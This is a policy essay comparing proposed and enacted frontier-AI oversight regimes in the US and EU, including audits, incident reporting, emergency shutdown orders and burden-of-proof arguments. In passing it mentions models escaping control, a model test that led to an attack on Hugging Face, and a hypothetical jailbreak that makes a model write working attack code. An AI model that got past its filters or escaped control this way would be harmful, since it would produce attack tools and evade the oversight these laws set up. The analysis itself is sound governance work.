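The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control that each company is supposed to have:

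1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The auditor has the narrow job of assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could confirm that a filter blocks everything the company meant it to block without judging whether that makes the model safe enough. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different audits.

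*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

The board committee may be the most useful part. After the 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. Directors who receive a written warning from an auditor will find it harder to say later that they didn't know. But shareholders sue over their own losses, so the threat of a lawsuit is weak when a disaster would mostly hurt other people.

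### California and New York

California's law turns some of developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

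New York's law is similar, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban, which was the only part that would have let the state enforce its own threshold. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

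These laws leave the judgement about risk with the developer. To punish a company, a state has to show that the company broke its own rules, hid an incident or misled people, which is much easier than proving that a model is too dangerous. But this gives developers another reason to keep their rules vague.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's law is the only one in the table that already lets a government order a frontier model off the market for safety reasons. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's cut-off. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

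A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers that sign it decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must justify their decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time they release the model. They don't have to wait for the office to respond before releasing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, though the law still applies to it.

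The AI Office can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web calls these compulsory rules a stark contrast to the June executive order.

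The most useful feature of this design is probably the intermediate step, which lets the Commission insist on a better safeguard without claiming that a catastrophe is about to happen. Its weakness is that the Commission has no deadline to act. The powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how quickly or strictly the Commission will use them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model escaping control, certain harmful acts by a model without meaningful human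 oversight, or weapons, including cyber weapons.

The definition excludes information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. Anthropic's main argument in June, that less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable 5 could, would therefore be weaker. Anthropic's lawyers could still argue that help from any public model is "publicly available", a phrase the definition also uses.

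Under the bill, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model's benefits were worth $20 billion and it might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion, it would pass as long as the chance of the disaster was below 2%, a threshold many people would find alarming. The test doesn't account for whether the people in danger are the ones who benefit. The developer will also supply most of the evidence about benefits, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

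The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would see unredacted records and report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This rule discourages leniency, but it also encourages the verifier to list every weakness it can think of, which could make the important ones harder to notice.

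The bill sets no penalty for a developer that ignores the verifier's recommendations. The commerce secretary can step in only if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". So a verifier could find a model's risk unacceptable and nobody would have to withdraw the model. The size of this gap depends on how courts read the bill's definition of an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one, since a secretary could argue that a risk is present today even if the disaster is years away.

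An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has to decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show the developer the evidence and prove that it is adequate.
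3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless a final order with written reasons replaces it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a fresh finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

If this had been the law in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, what Anthropic could do about it, and when the order would end. That would have been a large improvement. But courts generally couldn't have reviewed a provisional order on its own, and Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, so the suspension could have ended before a judge looked at it. The secretary could also have chosen the official who ran the hearing.

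The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence obtaining the models. A future secretary could cite the same concern and argue that export law still applies.

### The dispute over state laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on outside audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The affected laws include those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Five developers could comply with several sets of rules without much trouble, but contradictory rules would be a problem.

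The bill's timing is harder to defend, because the state laws would stop applying as soon as it passed into law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill but wants the state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

Trahan has since moved away from the original text. A summary from 19 November describes changes that would keep more protective state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

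### Review before release

In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026), of the think tank Third Way, criticises the FRONTIER Act because it never requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. He wants a compulsory review by either CAISI or licensed verifiers. He admits that government agencies can be slow and that giving them power over releases lets the White House interfere, but he replies that the White House already has a veto in practice, without published rules.

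The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to submit their models to the NSA for review before first releasing them and again after substantial changes. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, they could generally deploy a model only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

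But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may have its own uses for a model that it tells a developer to hold back. And if the NSA misses its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer can deploy the model.

Three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act before the midterm elections, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models. That is 50% longer than the NSA's basic period and would allow longer tests.

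A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators (Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar) had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. They had published no text by mid-September, and no later text is known.

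### Shutdowns by an agency or a court

The AI Kill Switch Act would have the government respond to harm that has already happened. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and they would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast.

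The bill's requirement for a working off switch is hard to object to, but its coverage is odd. It leaves out incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that inspired it. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this threshold would exempt a new model during its first months, when people know least about it.

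Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would decide whether the government could halt an AI model. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each large developer and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people dying or suffering serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

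A judge has no stake in the release and no political programme to defend, and has to give reasons. Federal judges can also issue a temporary order within hours. But few judges could tell whether a jailbreak gives access to a model's most dangerous abilities, so much would depend on whose experts they believed. The Next Web reported in October that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also directly benefit Anthropic, because under it Lutnick would have had to convince a judge before shutting down the company's models in June.

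### Prospects in Congress

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December, and any that don't pass by 3 January will have to start again in the new Congress. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan may now go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before the session ends.

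Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to bring bills forward. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects some openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain. Trump has been hostile to strong rules. In September he dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

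### One jailbreak under four designs

Suppose one of the largest developers released a model a month ago. An independent researcher sends the company a prompt that gets past its filters and makes the model write working attack code for publicly known software flaws. The company estimates that this would save a fairly skilled attacker about a week per attack, and freely available models give perhaps half as much help. Nobody has reported an actual attack.

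Under the White House Accord, the company decides, using the researcher's report and its own tests. It might have a new filter ready in days, but it has no deadline. The auditor may not hear about the problem until much later, and the researcher has no official to complain to. If a good filter would annoy paying customers by blocking harmless requests, the company has a reason to choose a weaker one. This arrangement is therefore more likely to miss a danger than to overreact to one.

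Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would also judge the risk. The company wouldn't have to report the jailbreak within 72 hours, because it isn't a "critical safety incident" when nobody has stolen the model, lost control of it or suffered harm. If the verifier found out, it would have no deadline for deciding whether its earlier approval still held. If it decided that the approval no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department, and the company's full response would be due 21 days after that. The commerce secretary probably couldn't suspend the model, since moderate help with attacks is hard to describe as an imminent catastrophe. A missed danger would still be more likely than a false alarm, but the department would at least learn if the verifier disagreed with the company.

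The American AI Security Act focuses mostly on the period before release. The NSA would already have examined the model, perhaps with stronger attacks than the researcher's, and might have found this jailbreak. If it hadn't, the company would again decide alone, unless its repair counted as a substantial change. The repaired version might then need a review of up to 60 days, which could tempt the company to leave the weaker version running or choose a smaller repair. This design makes false alarms more likely before release and missed dangers more likely afterwards.

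In the European Union, the company would act first and might have to update its report to the AI Office. The AI Office could then ask for the test results, try the jailbreak itself, and require a better filter if it had a serious concern. This might take a few weeks if the company cooperated, but a dispute could last months. The more likely error is missing a danger in the meantime, though the Commission could correct it without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

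So all four designs would probably leave the model online, unlike the directive that shut down Fable 5 over a roughly similar report. For a moderate jailbreak, that seems right. Suppose the repair takes three days, the jailbreak causes an expected $2 million of damage a day, and losing access to the model costs its users $50 million a day. Leaving the model online during the repair would then cost $6 million, while taking it offline would cost $150 million. A shutdown would be worthwhile only if the jailbreak caused more than $50 million of damage a day, or about $18 billion a year. A jailbreak that gave full access to the best hacking model in the world might cause that much damage, and only the American AI Security Act would have required the government to look for one before release.

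### Who should bear the burden of proof

The burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive, because the side that bears it loses. Suppose reviewers examine 100 models and can't reach a conclusion about 30 of them, of which 24 are safe and six are not. Requiring developers to prove safety would block the 24 safe models along with the six unsafe ones, while requiring the government to prove danger would allow the release of all 30. Requiring proof of safety is better only if releasing an unsafe model is more than four times as bad as blocking a safe one.

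Supporters of placing the burden of proof on developers add that it would produce more evidence. A developer knows its own model and can afford the tests, but it has little reason to run them if unclear cases are decided in its favour. If bearing the burden led developers to settle half of the unclear cases, they would lose only 12 safe models, and the rule would be worthwhile if a missed danger were more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

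The history of chemicals regulation shows how hard it can be for a government to prove that a risk justifies a ban. Under a 1976 law, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to show that an existing chemical posed an unreasonable risk and that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. The agency spent ten years working on a ban on most asbestos products, but a court overturned most of it in 1991, even though nobody seriously doubted that asbestos causes cancer. A government that couldn't meet this standard for asbestos would have little hope of meeting it for an AI model released a month ago.

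Sexton argues that the United States should vet AI before it reaches the public, as it does with cars, medicines and nuclear energy. It does vet medicines and nuclear power stations in advance, but not cars. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the government tests some of them afterwards and has to prove a defect if a company contests a recall. The comparison with cars supports something closer to the FRONTIER Act. The car system also depends on detailed standards, which AI doesn't have yet.

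Critics of putting the burden of proof on developers reply that nobody can prove a model safe. Testers can show that they found no serious jailbreak, but not that none exists, so officials who demanded proof could refuse any model they liked. That power would be especially dangerous if the officials already disliked a company, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests. If the government has to produce evidence instead, a court can check it. A heavy burden on developers could also favour the largest companies, which can most easily afford the extra tests.

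The critics are right about certainty, but a law can require less, such as the "strong argument" in Anthropic's recommended standard for the industry, which a careful company could sometimes provide. Similarly, a government that bears the burden needn't prove that a disaster will happen. If officials restrict any model with more than a 5% chance of being unsafe, as in the earlier example, a court that required proof that a model was more likely unsafe than safe would overrule them in most of the cases where they were right to act. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem, because the secretary has to prove a material risk, and a judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

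The burden of proof can also change over time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could first act on a preliminary determination but would soon have to defend it at a hearing. This makes sense for a danger that may spread within days, but a 45-day order based on thin evidence is long for a company whose customers can switch to a competitor within hours. A first order of a week or two would keep most of the protection if CAISI had testers ready to start the day it was issued.
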